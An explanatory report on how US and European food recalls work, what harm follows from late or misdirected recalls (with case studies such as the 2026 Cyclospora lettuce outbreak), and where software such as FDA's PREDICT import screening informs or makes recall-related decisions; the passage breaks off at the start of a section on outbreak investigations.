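# AI in food safety recalls: how it should be supervised and what happens when recalls fail

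## What is a food recall, and who decides on one?

A food recall is the removal of unsafe or mislabelled food from sale, with notice to buyers. In the United States, the usual causes are bacteria such as *Salmonella* and *Listeria*, and allergens missing from the label. In *High-risk food recalls in the United States*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) classified 26,877 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recall records from 2012 to 2024 and attributed 37.6% to bacteria and 33.6% to undeclared allergens. Clean plants, inspection and testing should keep such food out of shops, and a recall limits the harm when they fail.

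Companies carry out food recalls, and public agencies press for them and check them. Both companies and agencies now use software for parts of this work. Some of it is simple automation, such as a till that rejects a recalled product's barcode. Some is artificial intelligence (AI) that looks for hazards in test results, import records or complaints. People still make most recall decisions, and there is no known published case of an AI system ordering a food recall by itself. How much harm a software error could do depends on which of a recall's many steps it occurs in.

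### One lot of milk powder

On 3 August 2025 a fire set off the sprinklers at a plant in Turlock, California, where California Dairies Inc. makes milk powder. Some of its customers put the powder into foods that get no further treatment to kill bacteria. According to FDA, as reported in *California Dairies turns down three FDA requests for wider milk powder recall* (Pilet, 2026), the company restarted production four days later without cleaning or sanitising some of the equipment that touches the powder. The company then found *Salmonella* in 10 lots of nonfat dried milk (a lot is the food made in one batch or period, identified by a printed lot code). FDA found the bacterium in two more samples, from powder made in November.

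A positive test on a product is the easiest first signal to work with, because it identifies both the food and the lot. Often the first signal is sick people, and investigators then have to do a traceback, following the food from the patients back to its source. *Regulatory responses to foodborne illness outbreaks in the United States* (Prabhukhot, 2026) gives the dates for the 2024 *Listeria* outbreak from Boar's Head deli meats. The first of 61 cases dates from 29 May. On 12 July the Agriculture Department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which regulates meat, poultry and egg products, opened an investigation, and its traceback with state officials led to a single plant. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that tracks disease, announced the outbreak on 19 July. Maryland's health department confirmed *Listeria* in an unopened package of the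 plant's liverwurst on 25 July, and the firm recalled its liverwurst the next day, 58 days after the first case.

Laboratories use whole genome sequencing to link patients with each other and with a food. They read nearly all the DNA of the bacteria in each sample and count the differences between samples. Few differences suggest a common source, but a mismatch does not rule out a food. CDC and FDA named slivered onions as the likely source of the 2024 McDonald's outbreak even though the *E. coli* from the supplier's onions did not match the patients' strain. Many investigations never identify a food, which leaves nothing to recall. Prabhukhot found that no food had been identified in 51 (44%) of 116 outbreaks that FDA listed between late 2020 and mid-2025.

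In the milk powder case, everyone knew which food was involved, but FDA and the company disagreed about recall scope, meaning the products, lots, dates and places that a recall covers. FDA recommended a wider recall twice in January 2026 and again on 13 March. On 16 March the company agreed to recall powder from two short periods, in August and November. FDA replied on 30 March that this was not enough, and the company began its more limited recall on 20 April. According to Pilet, FDA considered all powder made at the Turlock South plant between 7 August 2025 and 5 February 2026 adulterated, a legal term that includes food made in conditions that may have contaminated it. FDA did not mean that every lot had tested positive or shipped.

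A recall can cover only the lots that failed a test, or everything made under the same bad conditions. Bacteria do not spread evenly through powder, so a clean sample proves little about the rest of its lot, which favours the wider recall. A narrower recall spares food that may well be safe. FSIS's directive to its staff, *Managing Adulterated or Misbranded Meat, Poultry, and Egg Products* (2023), lists sanitation, how the plant defines a lot, and whether it works leftover product back into later batches as factors that should decide the scope for meat. It also lists the plant's records "or lack thereof", so a plant with poor records will struggle to defend a small recall.

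Notice then travels down the supply chain. Under the federal text *Recall communications* (eCFR), the recalling firm has to notify its direct customers promptly, and where appropriate those customers notify theirs. SKS Copack, a drinks company in Cerritos, California, heard from its supplier that a lot of low-heat nonfat dry milk powder had tested positive. It pulled the powder from its stock, halted shipments and recalled drinks that had gone to cafes, restaurants and direct-delivery customers in 25 states, though nobody had reported an illness (Quartz, 2026). SKS Copack announced the recall on 22 May, a month after the powder recall began. FDA's *2026 Recalls of Food Products Associated with Powdered Milk from California Dairies* (2026) lists it among eleven such entries, which also cover Ghirardelli drink mixes, potato chips, popcorn seasoning and cheese bread. Once the powder was in a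 product such as chips, its lot code was of no use to shoppers, because the bag carried another company's name and code.

FDA tends to assign its risk class later still, so shops have to act before they know how seriously it takes the danger. Utz recalled its chips on 4 May. *Potato chip recall upgraded to FDA's highest risk level* (Gunn, 2026) reported that by 2 July FDA had put a chip recall, apparently this one, in its top class. The California public health department's notice of the Ghirardelli recall (CDPH, 2026) lists the class as "N/A".

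The last step in a recall is to check whether the food is gone. FDA's recall policy, reproduced in Lexaris' *21 CFR Part 7*, provides for effectiveness checks, in which someone contacts the businesses that received the food to verify that they got the notice and acted on it. The recall plan sets how many of these businesses to contact: all (level A), more than 10% but not all (B), 10% (C), 2% (D) or none (E). The firm ordinarily does the checks and reports to FDA, generally every two to four weeks, on how many customers it notified, how many answered and how much product it has accounted for. FDA terminates the recall once the firm has made all reasonable efforts and it is "reasonable to assume" that the product is gone, so a recall can end without a count of every package. For meat and poultry, FSIS staff do the checks.

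### Who holds which decision

The firm decides whether to recall a food and, initially, how much of it to recall. The FDA, which oversees most food other than meat, poultry and processed eggs, can recommend or formally request a recall, review the firm's plan and classify the recall. An ad hoc committee of FDA scientists evaluates the hazard to inform the classification, considering whether anyone has fallen ill, how serious and how likely the harm is, and which groups, such as children, face the most risk.

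The FSIS directive sets out a standing procedure for recalls. A meat plant that learns it has shipped adulterated or misbranded product must tell FSIS within 24 hours. A committee of specialists in science, policy, enforcement and public communication then reviews the evidence, and should recommend a recall if it shows that the product is adulterated or misbranded and some of the product is still in commerce. There are exceptions, and the committee should not recommend a recall if, for instance, it cannot readily identify the scope. A senior official must approve any recall recommendation. The firm can put its case before the committee, and it gets 30 minutes to check the draft public notice for errors.

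CDC counts illnesses and looks for what the patients have in common, but it does not regulate food. The states do much of the laboratory work and have powers of their own. They usually lead recalls by the meat plants they inspect, and the Texas Department of State Health Services' *Recall of Meat and Poultry Products* (2024) describes one state's procedure. Companies do not always comply with state orders. In September 2026 Connecticut ordered a hot sauce maker to cease and desist because of a botulism risk and asked it to take its sauces off the market, but the company refused to comply with the order, according to Food Safety News' *Sauce company refuses to comply with cease and desist order* (2026).

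Most recalls are voluntary, since the firm has the sales records and can reach its customers the same day. FDA's policy, in the Lexaris copy, is to treat recall as an alternative to court action and to prefer it to seizure when many lots have been widely distributed, because recall generally protects consumers better. FSIS cannot order a recall, but if a meat company refuses to conduct one, the agency can detain the product and ask the Department of Justice to seize it. FDA can order recalls, and the National Agricultural Law Center attributes the difference to inspection. FSIS can catch problems before meat goes on sale, while most food under FDA reaches the shelf without prior inspection.

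The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 gave FDA the power to order food recalls. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Mandatory Food Recalls* (2018), FDA can use this power when there is a reasonable probability both that a food is adulterated or lacks a required allergen label and that it will cause serious harm or death to people or animals. FDA must first offer the firm, in writing, the chance to recall voluntarily. If the firm declines, FDA may order it to stop distribution and must offer an informal hearing within two days of that order. FDA can order a recall only after these steps, and only the FDA Commissioner can issue the order. Infant formula is excluded because it has its own recall rules.

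FDA issued its first mandatory recall order in April 2018, over kratom, a herbal product, contaminated with *Salmonella*. When a firm refuses a recall, FDA can also warn the public or send the firm a warning letter. In October 2026 D&M Smoked Fish, a New York firm, declined to recall cold smoked sprats made without controls against the bacterium that causes botulism, and FDA warned the public instead (Food Safety News, *FDA issues warning about cold smoked fish because of botulism risk*, 2026). In the milk powder dispute, FDA sent a warning letter dated 24 July saying that the company had still not recalled all the affected powder it had sold. So the power to order a recall gives weight to FDA's requests, but a firm can still resist for months over how much product to recall.

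### Classes, alerts and outbreaks

Both agencies sort recalls into three classes by how dangerous the food is to health. The definitions below are FDA's, from the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations.

| Class | FDA's definition, in short | An example from FSIS | Share of FDA records, 2012–2024 (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Ready-to-eat meat containing pathogens | 44.2% |
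| II | Temporary or reversible harm possible, or a remote chance of serious harm | Hydrolysed soy protein missing from the label | 50.1% |
| III | Harm unlikely | Excess water in meat | 5.8% |

FDA appears to number recalls product by product, so a single incident can create many records and distort the shares. The figures still show how much a recall's class depends on the hazard. Of recalls for bacteria in dairy foods, 84.3% were Class I. For undeclared allergens, the share ranged from 20.5% in bakery goods to 48.5% in fresh produce. FDA scientists also consider factors missing from the public records, such as the amount of allergen and who was likely to eat the food, so this range doesn't necessarily mean that recalls were classified inconsistently.

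In a market withdrawal, unlike a recall, a firm removes a product that has only a minor violation or none. If the product never left the firm's control, the removal is a stock recovery. A public health alert is a warning without a recall. FSIS issues one when it cannot identify the product or the responsible firm, when a firm refuses to act, or when the food is no longer on sale but may still be in home freezers. An outbreak means that one contaminated food or drink has given at least two people the same illness. It can begin well before any recall and may never lead to one. When FDA added an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, a parasitic illness, to its table of active investigations in mid-July 2026, CDC had 1,645 confirmed domestic cases and more than 5,100 others awaiting analysis (Association of Food and Drug Officials, 2026).

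In the European Union, Article 19 of the General Food Law (Regulation 178/2002) requires a business with reason to believe that its food is unsafe to withdraw it from the market and inform the authorities. If the food may have reached consumers, the business must tell them why it is being withdrawn and, where nothing less would protect them, recall what they have bought. National authorities can order a withdrawal or a recall, and they warn each other through the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed. Great Britain kept the same duty in its own law after leaving the EU, and Northern Ireland still follows the EU rules. In the UK, the Food Standards Agency and Food Standards Scotland publish the alerts, while local authorities do most of the enforcement. In the United States, by contrast, a firm that FDA asks to recall unsafe food has no legal duty to do so until FDA issues an order.

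### Where software comes in

Four kinds of software matter here, and the milk powder can illustrate them all. A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote and can read, such as "if the lot code is on the list, refuse the sale." Chen and colleagues used fixed rules to sort their records, classifying any recall reason that contained the word "Salmonella" as bacterial contamination. Such a rule applies exactly as written, so it would miss a misspelled "Salmonella" if the person who wrote it hadn't allowed for misspellings.

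A predictive model calculates its weights from past cases and returns a number. It might use the Turlock plant's record, which includes a sprinkler soaking and *Salmonella* in government samples from 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, to estimate the chance that the next lot is contaminated. Logistic regression, one of the simplest such models, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Somebody still has to choose the alarm threshold, the estimated risk above which the system raises an alert or acts.

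A language model learns from a huge body of text to continue a piece of writing, which enables it to read and write. It could pick out the product, lots and dates from a supplier's recall letter, or draft the notice to customers. It can also write a fluent sentence that contains a wrong lot code. An agent is software, today usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions and chooses each one based on the result of the last. Given the same letter, an agent might search the production records for every drink that contains the powder, place a hold on those drinks (a temporary stop on moving or selling food while people investigate a suspected problem) and email the cafes.

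Software can inform nearly every step of a recall. It can rank complaints and samples, match invoices during a traceback, list the lots that shared a production line, suggest a recall class based on earlier cases, and pick which customers to telephone in an effectiveness check. It can make fewer decisions by itself, namely placing a hold, sending a notice, or electronically blocking a sale at the till. It cannot order a mandatory recall, because the law leaves that to the Commissioner. But ranking can also amount to a decision. If staff have time to open only the first 50 of 1,000 complaints, the software's ranking determines which 950 go unread.

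## What harm follows when a recall is late, incomplete or aimed at the wrong food?

Few outbreaks of food poisoning lead to a recall, but more than half of the deaths occur in those that do. In *Food recalls associated with foodborne disease outbreaks, United States, 2006–2016*, Qiu, Dewey-Mattia and colleagues (2021) examined 8,017 outbreaks in CDC's records, leaving out those that began with a sick food handler. They linked 226 of them (3%) to recalls. These 226 outbreaks made 16,106 people ill and caused 111 of the 204 deaths in all the outbreaks studied.

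An outbreak's severity usually comes before the recall, so we can't conclude that bad recalls caused the 111 deaths. An outbreak that puts many people in hospital leads to more interviews, more laboratory work and more pressure on the firm, and it is more likely to come from a factory product that a firm can recall. Half of the outbreaks with recalls (115 of 226) had exposed people in more than one state, compared with 2% of other outbreaks, and those 115 account for 99 of the 111 deaths. Sanchez, Simpson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Risk Factors of Recall-Associated Foodborne Disease Outbreaks in the United States*, found the same pattern in a longer series, from 1998 to 2019. The odds of a recall were 11 to 13.5 times as high for multistate outbreaks after they adjusted for the pathogen, the type of food and the stage at which contamination occurred. However, in 41% of the outbreaks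 nobody had recorded whether there was a recall, and they had to count these as outbreaks without one.

Qiu and colleagues give a death rate of 2.6% for outbreaks with recalls and 0.2% for those without. These are averages across outbreaks, so a *Listeria* outbreak with five patients and one death counts equally with a *Salmonella* outbreak with 500 patients and no deaths. Across all patients, the chance of dying was about 0.7% in outbreaks with recalls (111 deaths in 16,106 illnesses), still about ten times the rate of roughly 0.07% in outbreaks without them.

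The timing of the recalls bears more directly on harm. In 61 of the 226 outbreaks (27%), the recall came between the first and last illnesses, early enough that it might have prevented some cases. In 109 (48%), it came after the last known illness. In 3%, it came before the first illness, presumably because people ate food that was already under recall or had eaten it just before. The dates were missing or inconclusive for the remaining 22%. Recalls of food that spoils quickly tend to come too late. Only three of the 30 recalls linked to molluscs, nearly all of them oysters, came during the outbreak, while 20 came afterwards. Sprout recalls were more timely, with seven of 16 during the outbreak. Qiu and colleagues suggest that investigators identify sprouts as the source faster because few people eat them.

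The 48% probably understates how often the authorities identify a food too late, because FSIS's public health alerts about meat no longer on sale don't count as recalls. But the data also leave out the best recalls, which biases the figure in the other direction. If a firm finds *Salmonella* in a sample and recalls the lot before anyone falls ill, there is no outbreak for CDC to record.

More recent figures cover the number of recalls but not their timing. Zhang, Wong and Schaneberg (2026), in *Microbiological Hazards, Not Undeclared Allergens, Dominate United States Food Recalls*, counted 24,761 recalled products in FDA's records for the fiscal years 2013 to 2025. These came from 6,674 recalls, an average of 3.7 products each. The yearly count fell from a mean of 2,403 products in 2013–2017 to 1,593 in 2018–2025. They found no significant correlation between recalls and outbreak illnesses,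 but they had only 11 years of illness data, so the test could easily have missed a real link. A low count in a given year could mean either that little food was contaminated or that nobody found the contamination.

### What a week's delay costs

The benefit of a recall depends on how much of the food people have yet to eat. A simple model makes this explicit:

illnesses averted = units still uneaten × risk of illness per unit × share of those units removed or discarded

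A late recall prevents fewer illnesses, as an invented example shows. A firm has sold 100,000 contaminated packs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making someone ill, so about 100 people will fall ill without a recall. Customers eat half of the remaining packs every seven days, and a recall removes 60% of the packs still in shops and kitchens. A recall on day 7, when 50,000 packs remain, prevents 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 30 illnesses. By day 21 only 12,500 remain, and the same recall prevents 7.5.

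The last column of the table shows a food with a long shelf life, such as peanut butter or milk powder. People eat half of it every 70 days.

| Day of recall | Packs left | Illnesses averted, 60% removed | Illnesses averted, 90% removed | Food that keeps, 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| 7 | 50,000 | 30 | 45 | 56 |
| 14 | 25,000 | 15 | 22.5 | 52 |
| 21 | 12,500 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 49 |

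For the fresh food, each day of delay cuts the number of illnesses a recall can avert by a little over 9%. A recall on day 21 that removed every pack would avert 12.5 illnesses, the same number as a recall on day 7 that removed only a quarter of the packs. For the food that keeps, a two-week delay matters much less and the share of packs removed matters more. Zhang and colleagues found that FDA took a median of 38 days to assign a recall its risk class. By then the fresh food in the example would be almost gone, and removing 60% of what was left would avert between one and two illnesses.

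The estimate for an incomplete recall needs one more factor, the share of contaminated packs that the recall covers. If it covers only half of them, it averts 15 illnesses instead of 30. If the firm recalls the wrong food, that share is zero and the recall averts no illnesses, however quickly everyone acts. A recall can also cover the right packs but remove a smaller share of them because stores keep selling them, as happened with ByHeart infant formula in 2025.

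How many deaths a late recall causes depends on the hazard. Moving the recall from day 7 to day 21 adds 22.5 illnesses. At the pooled death rate of 0.7%, that is about 0.16 deaths, or one death for every six such delays. Invasive listeriosis kills very roughly one patient in six, and at that rate a single two-week delay would cause nearly four deaths. The estimate is the same whether a slow laboratory, a reluctant firm or a badly tuned computer model caused the delay.

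The model treats every pack as equally risky, although contamination is clustered. It also assumes that the firm sold everything on day 0, but if the plant is still shipping, a delay adds new packs to those already sold. *Listeria* can multiply in a refrigerator, so the packs people eat last may be the most dangerous. If they are, a late recall would prevent more harm than the table suggests. The model also ignores the possibility that the people who throw the food away may not be those it would have harmed.

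### The lettuce outbreak of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the United States had its largest recorded outbreak of cyclosporiasis. The parasite that causes it, *Cyclospora*, spreads through human faeces in water or soil. According to CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026), iceberg lettuce from Taylor Farms de Mexico, a processor in central Mexico, caused 12,883 laboratory-confirmed infections in 21 states. At least 570 people went to hospital and two died, both in Michigan. ABC30's *US officials declare an end to record-setting cyclospora outbreak* (2026) reported nearly 20,000 confirmed cases nationally from 1 May, thousands of them with no known link to this lettuce. The worst earlier year, 2019, had about 4,700.

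The first patients fell ill on 14 June. On 2 July Michigan's health department held a call about *Cyclospora* with Yum Brands, owner of the restaurant chain Taco Bell, and then asked what the company could do that week to reduce future cases. Taco Bell replied that it had no complaints or reports of illness tied to its lettuce. Michigan's state epidemiologist wrote that interviews with patients had given "a strong signal" to keep working with the chain. *Bloomberg: Taco Bell told of potential contaminated lettuce July 2* (Gritton, 2026) summarised these details from documents that Bloomberg News obtained. On 4 July the state advised commercial kitchens to take extra care with lettuce and leafy greens, and by 7 July Taco Bell had begun to pull lettuce from some of its Michigan restaurants.

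Federal advice came later. On 16 July, according to FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026), the agencies announced 1,644 cases among people who had eaten at Taco Bell in five states. Michigan had analysed the meals of 190 of them, and 90% reported eating iceberg lettuce. That alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because much of what Taco Bell sells contains lettuce. The traceback made the case much stronger because it linked all the restaurants where the sick people had eaten to one supplier, while other restaurants in the same states bought their lettuce elsewhere. On 17 July, Taylor Farms de Mexico recalled all its iceberg lettuce from central Mexico.

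The recall came 33 days after the first illness and 15 days after Michigan's call. CDC concluded that most of the illnesses had begun before the recall. Infections also peaked before it, at more than 1,000 people in a single day, and averaged fewer than two a day in August. The recall stopped further sales, but it can't explain all of that fall, because some restaurants had already stopped using the lettuce and lettuce doesn't keep. It also came too late for the earliest shipments. The restaurant lettuce on FDA's list was shipped between 29 June and 16 July, so anyone who fell ill on 14 June had eaten lettuce shipped earlier. Both of the people who died had serious underlying conditions and fell ill before 17 July, so even a fully effective recall that day would have been too late for them.

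Would an earlier recall have been reasonable? On 2 July officials had interviews that pointed to a restaurant chain, but the federal agencies hadn't yet announced a food or a supplier. *CDC declares cyclospora outbreak over* (Lotz, 2026) reported that health officials said the parasite was hard to trace because fresh produce has a short life and symptoms appear long after infection. The recall was rightly based on interviews and invoices, since waiting for a laboratory to find the parasite would have taken much longer. On 18 July FDA announced that a lettuce sample from the border had tested positive, but it withdrew the result the next day as a false positive. *FDA found Cyclospora at Taylor Farms lettuce operation* (Beach, 2026) reported that FDA didn't announce finding *Cyclospora* in the processing plant's wastewater and a grower's drainage ditch until 2 October, and even then couldn't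 establish how the lettuce had become contaminated.

Holding the suspect lettuce in early July would have been better, at least in Michigan. Replacing lettuce for two weeks costs little compared with an outbreak on this scale, and Taco Bell showed it was feasible by doing so in some restaurants. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, later wrote to FDA that "notable delays and a lack of transparency" had hindered the response (Food Safety Magazine, *With Cyclospora Lettuce Outbreak Over, Taylor Farms Speaks Up*).

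The case count kept rising long after the lettuce had gone, from 1,947 on 24 July to 6,358 on 5 August and 11,458 on 27 August. Up to six weeks can pass between a person's first symptoms and a report to CDC, and by early August CDC had also started to count people who had eaten the recalled lettuce anywhere, not just at Taco Bell. Anyone who judged the recall by new reports, or trained a model to do so, would have concluded that it had failed. The dates on which patients fell ill are a better measure, though records of them take weeks to complete and people fall ill some time after eating the contaminated food.

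### Blaming the wrong food

A warning issued early may name the wrong food. In June 2008 FDA warned consumers, first in New Mexico and Texas and then across the country, not to eat certain raw red tomatoes, because people infected with a rare strain of *Salmonella* kept reporting that they had eaten them. The main source turned out to be peppers. FDA lifted the tomato warning on 17 July and a few days later found the strain on a jalapeño at a distributor in Texas. Barton Behravesh, Mody and colleagues (2011), in *2008 Outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul Infections Associated with Raw Produce*, counted 1,500 illnesses and two deaths.

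A real statistical association misled the investigators. In their first comparison of patients with healthy people, the patients had more than five times the odds of having eaten raw tomatoes. But tomatoes and jalapeños are eaten together in salsa, and diners may not remember the chopped peppers. Investigators made more progress by studying groups of people who fell ill after eating at the same restaurant, because they could look up each dish's ingredients. For about six weeks, the national warning was mainly about the wrong food, so shops had no reason to remove the peppers. Growers estimated their losses at more than $100 million. Nobody knows how many illnesses a correct warning in June would have prevented, and CDC never entirely ruled out that tomatoes had carried the strain early in the outbreak.

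The German outbreak of 2011 was far deadlier. *Epidemic Profile of Shiga-Toxin–Producing Escherichia coli O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany* (Frank, Werber and colleagues, 2011) reports 3,816 cases and 54 deaths. Of the patients, 845 developed haemolytic uraemic syndrome, in which the bacterial toxin destroys red blood cells and damages the kidneys. On 26 May Hamburg's health minister announced that a laboratory had found toxin-producing *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain. The laboratory was right, but by 31 May further tests showed that the strain on the cucumbers was different from the one in the patients. On 10 June the federal authorities named sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony as the source and lifted their advice against eating raw cucumbers, tomatoes and lettuce. Investigators later traced the sprouts to fenugreek seeds from Egypt.

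Investigators had missed sprouts because patients didn't remember eating them. In one study, only about a quarter of patients reported eating any. Buchholz, Bernard and colleagues (2011), in *German Outbreak of Escherichia coli O104:H4 Associated with Sprouts*, got round this by using bills, photographs and the kitchen's recipes to establish what each guest had been served at a restaurant where several groups had eaten. Guests whose dishes contained sprouts were about 14 times as likely to have fallen ill, and sprouts accounted for every case among the guests.

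The dates don't support blaming Hamburg's mistaken announcement about cucumbers for many of the 54 deaths. New illnesses peaked around 22 May, four days before the announcement, and investigators kept looking at other foods after it. The mistake may have delayed the investigation by some days and so led to some deaths, but no one has shown how many. The economic damage is clearer. Spanish exporters estimated their losses at €200 million a week, Russia banned vegetables from the whole EU, and the EU paid growers about €227 million in compensation.

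Officials correctly found an association with tomatoes in 2008 and bacteria on a cucumber in 2011, but they concluded too much from each finding. They needed a different kind of evidence, such as recipes or a strain match, because more data of the same kind would not have helped much. The 2026 lettuce recall had a second kind of evidence, the traceback, so the false positive did not undermine it.

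Wrong or needlessly wide recalls cost money even when they make nobody ill. Sanchez and colleagues cite a 2011 industry estimate that a recall costs about $10 million directly, not counting lawsuits and lost sales. A recall can also harm health if people depend on the food. Abbott's 2022 recall of infant formula, for example, worsened a national shortage in the United States.

### Who suffers most, and who acts on a notice

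The same contaminated food can make one person briefly ill and kill another. *Listeria* is most dangerous to older people, people with weakened immune systems, and pregnant women, who may hardly feel ill but can lose the pregnancy or pass the infection to the baby. Zhang and colleagues note that *Listeria* has the highest fatality rate of any common foodborne pathogen and caused the largest share of outbreak deaths in the years they studied. Toxin-producing *E. coli* usually does its worst damage to the kidneys of young children. Infants fed contaminated formula are exposed at every feed, and people with a food allergy can have a serious reaction if a single word is missing from the label. The people worst affected are not always those expected to be most at risk. In the 2011 *E. coli* outbreak in Germany, nearly nine in ten of the patients with kidney complications were adults, and about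 two thirds were women.

The model's risk per unit is therefore an average across people whose risks differ widely. A recall that reaches 60% of kitchens but misses the nursing homes may prevent few of the deaths, even if it removes most of the food.

Little is known about how many people act on a recall notice at home, because effectiveness checks stop at businesses and no one routinely checks refrigerators. The evidence comes mostly from surveys. Hallman, Cuite and Hooker (2009), in *Consumer Responses to Food Recalls*, interviewed 1,101 Americans by telephone in the late summer of 2008, just after the tomato scare. Most said they paid close attention to recalls, but only about 60% had ever looked for a recalled food at home, and about 10% had ever found one. About 12% said they had eaten food they believed to be under recall. Many thought recalls were more relevant to other people than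 to themselves.

These answers are old, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. They also can't be used as the share removed in the model, because someone who once looked for a recalled food may ignore the next five notices, while others may never have looked because they had no reason to. Polls about shopping are no better a guide. In a 2010 Harris poll that Sanchez and colleagues cite, 36% of consumers said they would never again buy a product or brand after learning of a recall, but this measures anger at the company more than what people do with the recalled food they have at home.

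The notices are part of the problem. Qiu and colleagues say that a recall of long-lasting food can do more good if the public notice is timely, clear and convincing. The lettuce notice did not meet that standard. Bill Marler, a food safety lawyer, told Consumer Reports that the published version had no lot codes and identified Taylor Farms' customers only by letters. The notice listed 27 states but omitted West Virginia, which federal officials had already named as one of the five states with patients. A later version of the Consumer Reports article noted that FDA added West Virginia to the distribution map on 24 July, a week after the recall. It also described widespread confusion over the agency's changing updates. FDA eventually confirmed 31 states.

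Shoppers who bought the Marketside lettuce at Walmart could compare the date on the bag with the recall notice, but someone eating a taco had no bag to check and depended on whether the restaurant had acted.

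## Where is AI used in recall decisions today, and how much does it decide?

Suppose a restaurant chain runs software that compares customers' complaints with delivery records. One morning it finds that most complaints of stomach illness come from restaurants that buy lettuce from the same processor. How much the software decides depends on what the chain has set it up to do next. There are four degrees of delegation:

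- The software informs if it shows a manager the pattern and leaves the manager to work out what to do.
- It recommends if it proposes a particular action, such as a hold on the lettuce, which happens only if the manager agrees.
- It acts unless stopped if it warns the manager that a hold will start at noon, and the hold starts unless the manager cancels it.
- It acts alone if it holds the lettuce at once and the manager finds out afterwards.

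The middle of this scale matters because a busy manager may do nothing. The lettuce then stays on sale if the software only recommends removing it, but comes off sale at noon if the software acts unless stopped. The degree applies to each decision rather than to the whole system, because a program can advise on one kind of decision and make another by itself, as FDA's import screening does.

### Imported food

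FDA's best-documented software for food is used at the border, long before any recall. In *Managing Change in Regulatory Work*, a set of slides for a workshop of food regulators, Todd (2026) puts food imports at about 15 million shipments a year from up to 125,000 foreign facilities. FDA physically inspects less than 1% of those shipments, or fewer than 150,000, so it needs a way to choose which ones to inspect.

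FDA screens imports with PREDICT, a system that scores each line of an import entry (roughly, one product in a shipment). *FDA - PREDICT* (2026), a privacy assessment from FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), describes the system as a rules engine. Its inputs include the product and its ingredients, the country of origin, the firms involved, and their record of inspections, laboratory results, refused shipments and recalls. It returns a risk score, a percentile rank and a breakdown of the score. PREDICT sends higher-risk lines to FDA staff called Entry Reviewers, who decide how to handle them. Relatively low-risk lines go through "without further review".

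PREDICT recommends what FDA reviewers should do with suspect products and releases the rest itself. Reviewers see only the lines that the software has flagged, so a contaminated product with a low score is released without human review. FDA staff control which kinds of food pass because they write the rules and can change them, but they don't check each line. FDA can still test the food after release and press for a recall, but by then the importer may have sold it.

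Todd uses PREDICT as an example of AI, under a broad definition that covers any sophisticated prediction. In its assessment, HHS answered "No" to the question of whether the system uses AI, and FDA has called its existing import screening "rules-based". If the distinction is between fixed rules and predictive models, the HHS answer is the better one. PREDICT makes more far-reaching decisions about food without a person than any other federal system, yet its own department does not regard it as AI.

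FDA has spent years testing whether predictive models could improve on those rules. It started with seafood, because more than 90% of the US supply is imported. The first phase, in 2019, tested the idea on data without affecting any shipments (FDA, 2022). From February to July 2021, FDA ran a model at all 328 ports of entry. Within seconds of analysing an import entry, the model showed the Entry Reviewer whether to take a sample. A third phase began on 15 August 2022, to find out whether FDA could run such models in-house.

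FDA's 2023 slides, *Needle in a Haystack*, describe the experiment it designed for that third phase. The plan was to take 2,000 samples in four equal groups. PREDICT would choose one group, the new model another, both together a third, and experts using neither would choose the fourth. Half the samples in each group would be tested for harmful bacteria and half for decomposition. The officers collecting the samples would not know which group a shipment belonged to, so they could not search harder where they expected the model to be right.

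FDA's models cover more than seafood. The agency has built separate ones for harmful bacteria, decomposition, unapproved antibiotics and toxic elements such as lead, and others that predict which food plants will fail an inspection. They use boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. Each sampling model estimates the risk for a supply chain, such as one firm's tuna, and a chart shows staff which factors raised or lowered the estimate.

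Another, undated version of FDA's *Needle in a Haystack* states that FDA uses these models to "enhance (not replace)" its existing targeting. Field staff see the predictions and decide what to sample, so the predictions serve as recommendations. The models predicted violations in about 17% of active supply chains, which accounted for 8% of import lines. On 15 million lines, that is 1.2 million, at least eight times as many as FDA inspects. Staff therefore have to choose among the flagged lines, so a flag alone does little to determine what they sample. The absence of a flag may have more effect, since staff with too many suspicious shipments have little reason to open one that looks clean. But FDA had never sampled 35% of the flagged supply chains, so the models can also direct staff to food they would have missed out of habit.

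By FDA's count, 175 of the samples that staff took mainly on a model's recommendation violated the rules. FDA also claims in the slides that 13.6 million people "did not get harmed" as a result, which is not believable. FDA took the 68 million kilograms of food that the samples represented, divided it into half-kilogram servings, and assumed that one serving in ten would have made someone ill. But contamination is rarely that uniform, and some of the models screen for lead or antibiotic residues, which seldom cause sudden illness. The weight also looks wrong, because FDA gives the food a declared value of $7.3 million, or about 11 cents a kilogram, which would be very cheap for seafood or spices.

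Taiwan has gone beyond a pilot. In 2020 its food authority introduced a system that combines the predictions of five algorithms to recommend which imported foods border staff should sample. *EL V.2 Model for Predicting Food Safety Risks at Taiwan Border Using the Voting-Based Ensemble Method* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes this system and a second version that uses seven algorithms. Here too, laboratory tests still establish whether the food is unsafe.

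FDA uses AI less when it inspects food plants inside the United States. Steven Musser, a senior official in its food programme, told a conference in May 2026 that he didn't see how an inspector could use it during an inspection. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*, reported that he saw more promise in using it to spot unusual patterns in imports and food fraud. Turow's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* says FDA has a pilot of this kind for shrimp. It says FDA also uses AI to choose low-risk facilities for a new one-day inspection, announced that month, but not whether staff confirm each choice. If they don't, this would be the closest FDA comes to letting AI act alone on food, and as with PREDICT, the decision would be to look less closely.

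### Outbreak investigations

The AI closest to an actual recall decision helps CDC find the food behind an outbreak. In a 2008 outbreak, patients remembered the tomatoes in their salsa but forgot the peppers. Shopping receipts don't depend on patients' memories, but somebody has to interpret them, because the same lettuce may appear as "org rom hrts 3pk" on one receipt and "romaine" on another.

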